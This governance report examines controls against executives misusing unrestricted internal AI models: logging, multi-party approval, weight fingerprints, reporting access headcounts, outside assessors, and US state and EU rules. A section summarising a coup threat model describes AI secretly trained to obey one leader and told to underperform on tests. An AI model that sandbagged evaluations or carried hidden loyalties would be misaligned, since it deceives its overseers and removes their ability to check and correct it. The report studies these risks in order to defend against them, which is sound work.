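| Admission | Tell staff to add a name | Create an account |
| Approval | Pressure or replace the approver | Change the setting without a request |
| Logging | Order an exemption | Switch it off |
| Audit | Decide who reads the findings | Remove entries before anyone reads them |
| Sanction | Decide not to punish | Hope that nobody notices |

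A company can deal with much of the risk of misuse by administrators itself. It can send logs to a server that another team runs and require two people to change a setting, which makes it harder for one administrator to act alone, as Snowden did. These measures work because the second team doesn't answer to the first, but both teams still answer to the chief executive.

Most of the known cases of misuse in police forces and intelligence agencies involve ordinary staff. There are far fewer leaders than ordinary staff, and leaders may also misuse these systems less often, or their subordinates may be slower to investigate them.

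### How exclusive access could help someone seize power

At worst, a leader could use a company's models to try to take over a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that a small group, or even one person, could do this in an established democracy with AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

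Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. A leader who could replace them with obedient AI systems would no longer need their cooperation.

Davidson and colleagues expect fewer people to have access to the strongest models over time. Rising costs may leave only a few companies able to build them, and a government might merge those into a single project. Each company would withhold its most dangerous models from the public, and perhaps from most of its staff. But its chief executive "could demand unrestricted access without monitoring", for example by arguing that monitoring wastes time or creates legal risk. Once AI does most of the research, the company may also stop giving human researchers access, so fewer colleagues would be able to object.

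A leader with exclusive access could have AI systems develop weapons or break into military computers. They could also have the company's AI secretly train the next generation of models to obey them, and tell those models to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate what the models can do.

The argument is much weaker if several companies have similar models, because each could help detect and resist misuse by the others. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how far AI will surpass people at political strategy. Models like Mythos Preview have made the part about hacking easier to believe since they published in April 2025.

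A developer has reason to want checks on its leaders even if it thinks a coup is unlikely, because an executive with unlogged access to an unrestricted model could also use it to break into a competitor's systems or spy on an employee who had complained.

### Controls that work against executives

Forethought recommends security that holds against "even the most senior insiders". Anyone using an unrestricted model would have to go through a service that logs and monitors their use, or get permission from several people. Even if a developer stopped training such models, technical staff could still produce one, since they often fine-tune models in their research. Davidson and colleagues say this problem needs more work.

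They also suggest taking a digital fingerprint of a model's weights straight after training and keeping copies in several safe places. If someone later retrains the model to obey them, the fingerprint will no longer match. Checking the fingerprint won't reveal an exemption, because an exemption changes the software around the model, not its weights.

A red team should then try to get hold of an unrestricted model under realistic conditions. To test the safeguards against misuse by executives, the team could arrange for the chief executive to phone an engineer one evening and ask for an urgent exemption, then see whether the engineer grants it.

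Forethought describes two ways to handle work that could serve a good or a bad purpose, such as training a model without safeguards. The developer could allow the work, log it, and later compare it with the official duties of the person who did it. Or the developer could train its models to refuse such work until several people approve it, and require more approvals for projects that use more computing power.

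The signatures are worth more if some come from outside the company. Suppose an executive needs three signatures for an improper project, and each employee has a 60 per cent chance of giving in to pressure. If they decide independently, the chance that all three sign is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 22 per cent.

If an outsider with a 5 per cent chance of giving in replaces one of them, the chance falls to

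0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 ≈ 2 per cent.

Employees who fear the same boss may well give in together. If they always do, the chance that all three people give in is 60 per cent if all are employees and 3 per cent if one is an outsider.

Forethought also wants developers to share logs with several trusted parties, because an executive can order an employee to delete an entry but can't order an outside auditor to do so. However, each extra copy of a full transcript gives someone another chance to steal dangerous answers. For routine checks, the developer could send outsiders only the log's latest hash every hour, which would let them detect changes without reading the log.

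A hash can't reveal a session that nobody logged, but an auditor could look for unlogged sessions by comparing the log with the computing power used. If the servers running the unrestricted model were busy for 1,000 hours in a week and the logged sessions account for only 940, someone has to explain the other 60 hours. Forethought recommends giving outsiders information about who uses AI systems, for what, and with how much computing power, which would make this check possible.

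### Few users and many overseers

Need-to-know rules reduce the number of people who can use a dangerous model, while Forethought wants to prevent any one group from having exclusive access to it. The chance of including someone who would misuse the model was about 1 per cent for the twelve evaluators, and would be 18 per cent for a group of 200 at the same rate per person. But if the chief executive is the only user, there may be nobody else to notice misuse.

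Davidson and colleagues recommend different degrees of sharing for different abilities:

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Political strategy | The public where possible, otherwise many independent parties |
| AI research | Employees from several teams, and auditors |
| Hacking | At first, only people who secure critical systems |
| Military research | A limited group, with several government bodies overseeing it |

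If a developer doesn't release its best strategy models, Forethought wants trusted parties to get the same access as the company's executives and the head of state. These could include the board, regulators, members of several political parties, journalists and officials from friendly countries. Those who don't get access should at least be able to monitor how others use the model.

This suggests a compromise for the most dangerous abilities, in which many people can check how a few people use the model. In the biology study, still only the twelve evaluators could query the unrestricted model. A board member, an outside auditor and a regulator could each see who had access, for which task and until when, and whether the daily logging tests had passed. Only the auditor could read the recorded sessions, and only with a second person's agreement. The chief executive could use the model only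 by applying to join the study on the same terms as everyone else.

This would work less well for political strategy. Someone planning to seize power might ask about legitimate subjects such as lobbying, alliances and election law, without any single session looking suspicious. Overseers could easily miss the plan, so it makes more sense to give the same help to the people who would oppose it.

### Written rules for internal use

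Stix and colleagues propose that developers write internal usage policies that set out who may use each internal model and under what conditions. Some cleared staff, such as security researchers, would have full access, while sales and product teams might have little or none. The policies would also cover AI systems that use other models, and permissions would narrow as models became more capable. Staff would have to agree to the policy, much as customers accept terms of service.

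An independent board would decide whether the company could use a new model internally and then write the policy for that use. The board could consist of outside experts or, for models that affect national security, government officials. It could review daily use, audit permissions after a near miss and have software lock out anyone who broke the rules. Stix and colleagues also mention resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants.

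They warn that such a board's effectiveness depends on its authority, and that others may be able to overrule or disband it. They give the example of OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. A board that oversees access would face the same problem if executives it had denied access could replace its members.

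The policy should therefore cover executives explicitly. If it grants full access to "selected staff" and the chief executive selects them, it hardly limits the chief executive.

### Reporting how many people have access

Delaney and colleagues want regulators to receive approximate numbers of employees and contractors with each kind of access, including access to unrestricted models and to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. They also ask whether the developer logs all use. A report might include these invented figures:

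| People who can | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt the newest internal model | 1,400 | 1,900 |
| Fine-tune it | 220 | 240 |
| Copy its weights | 20 | 21 |
| Prompt an unrestricted version | 12 | 60 |
| Prompt an unrestricted version without logging | 0 | 2 |

The regulator could ask why 48 more people need the unrestricted version and which two people are exempt from logging. If those two were the chief executive and an assistant, the regulator would have found an exemption that employees might be afraid to question.

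Delaney and colleagues recommend an update at least every three months, and within 14 days if a change undermines the company's argument that its internal use is safe. A fivefold increase in access to an unrestricted model could well be such a change.

Developers would send this information in a confidential annex, because an insider who knew how the company grants access and what it monitors could plan around both. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which they pay people to try to break into their systems. The headcounts alone are less sensitive, although a foreign intelligence service might find it useful to know that only 12 people have the access it wants. Developers could publish rough totals, which would let employees notice if a number looked wrong, and keep the details confidential.

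If the annex stays confidential, the public has to rely on the regulator to understand and act on it. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reporting is useful only to the extent that the regulator can assess what it receives.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules deal with internal use. The first is SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reprints the text. The second is New York's RAISE Act. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, but the details below come from the bill as introduced in January, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The third is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.

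| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Law, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Internal use | Publish an approach to the risks and send the state summaries of risk assessments | The same | Covers the developer's own use |
| Insiders | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights from them | The same | Protect against them, including senior management |
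| Deadline for reporting stolen weights | 15 days, if the theft leads to death or injury | 72 hours, on the same condition | 5 days |

The main duties in both state laws apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they decide most of what it contains. Neither law requires staff to state a purpose, get a second person's approval or use a logged account when they work with an unrestricted model. A company could apparently comply even if its framework exempted its executives from logging.

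The laws make it riskier for a company to break its own rules or mislead the public about them. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is the same for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

Both states' definitions of catastrophic risk also leave out some misuse by leaders. They cover expert-level help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. They cover a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so they might not cover one that an executive personally directed. They probably wouldn't cover using a model to plan a seizure of power by political means.

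California and New York require developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, developers can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state has to agree to it. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required public disclosure of these summaries, but late amendments made them confidential. California's emergency services office may show them only to staff with a specific need to know.

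New York's new office can also require further reporting, so it could ask for the headcounts that Delaney and colleagues recommend. SB 53 does not give California's office a general power to require further reporting.

California does more for employees who report their leaders. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, though they needn't share a report with an officer or director it accuses. Employees can also go to the state attorney general or a federal authority. But the protection covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and late amendments removed contractors. If the chief executive asked an engineer on another team for an exemption, the engineer might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The New York bill has no whistleblower provisions.

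The EU code comes closest to treating leaders as a threat. Its definition of "insider threats" lists senior management first, and its definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. The code's requirements on insiders include background checks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, but these checks are of little use against a founder who has run the company for years.

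Instead of following the code, developers can show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Act doesn't state explicitly whether it covers purely internal use, according to Delaney and colleagues.

The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter also doubted that the Commission had enough people to enforce it. In a statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called for a safety unit of 100 staff. They also wanted a dedicated channel for whistleblowers because existing protections had gaps.

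A company that writes its own rules can narrow them. Anthropic keeps a public record of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its safety standards (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025, the month it introduced stricter protection for its weights, it amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to protect against. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. California's law would now require Anthropic to publish and justify a material change of this kind within 30 days, but would not prevent it.

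### Outside assessors

Both state laws require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. Developers must also summarise the extent of outside evaluators' involvement when they release a new model. But the laws let developers choose those evaluators and decide what they may see.

Under the European Commission's code, outsiders count as independent only if they don't depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and reach their conclusions free from its control. An assessor who earned most of their income from one developer would probably not qualify.

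Redactions limit what the public can learn. Both state laws let a developer redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The developer must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. Anthropic redacted one incident completely in its August 2026 report. Forethought wants independent auditors to have enough access to check that redactions are appropriate and that the rest is accurate.

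The scope of an assessor's agreement may matter more than the redactions. An assessor who tests a model for dangerous abilities may have no reason to look at the list of exemptions or check whether the chief executive is on it. METR has examined controls on a developer's staff at least once, when a METR staff member tested Anthropic's monitoring of internal use. To check on leaders, an assessor would need the complete list of exemptions and the right to look into any of them without asking an executive first.

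Anthropic also has a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let the trust request an outside review of its risk reports. The company picks the reviewers, but the trust must approve them, which makes it harder for the company to choose friendly ones. The company must also brief the trust regularly. These powers concern the company's account of its risks, so they would expose an executive's private use of a model only if the reviewers looked beyond the report. They also come from a policy that Anthropic has revised three times since February.

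Government agencies face outside checks with more legal force:

| Outside check | Source of its access | What it can do about a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessor | Agreement with the developer | Publish what the agreement allows |
| Anthropic's trust | The company's own policy and structure | Request a review, or use its say over the board |
| Federal inspector general | Law | Report to Congress and recommend changes |
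| Court that oversees surveillance | Law | Refuse to approve the government's procedures |

An inspector general has a legal right to an agency's records, so the agency can't withdraw access by ending a contract. But inspectors general can't force an agency to fix what they find. In 2022, the NSA's inspector general was still reporting that the agency had not properly implemented the two-person rule it announced in 2013. Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025.

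Courts can do more, because an agency may need their permission to continue an activity. The FBI, for example, needs it to keep searching Section 702 data. No court or regulator has to approve a developer's decision to let its chief executive use an unrestricted model.

Assessors who work inside a developer could misuse a model or leak a research method, so the developer should log and review their use as it does for its own staff. But if executives alone decide whether an assessor has broken the rules, they could use a minor breach as an excuse to remove someone who had asked about the executives' own access. An outside body, such as the trust or a regulator, should have to agree before the developer cuts off an assessor's access for more than a few days.
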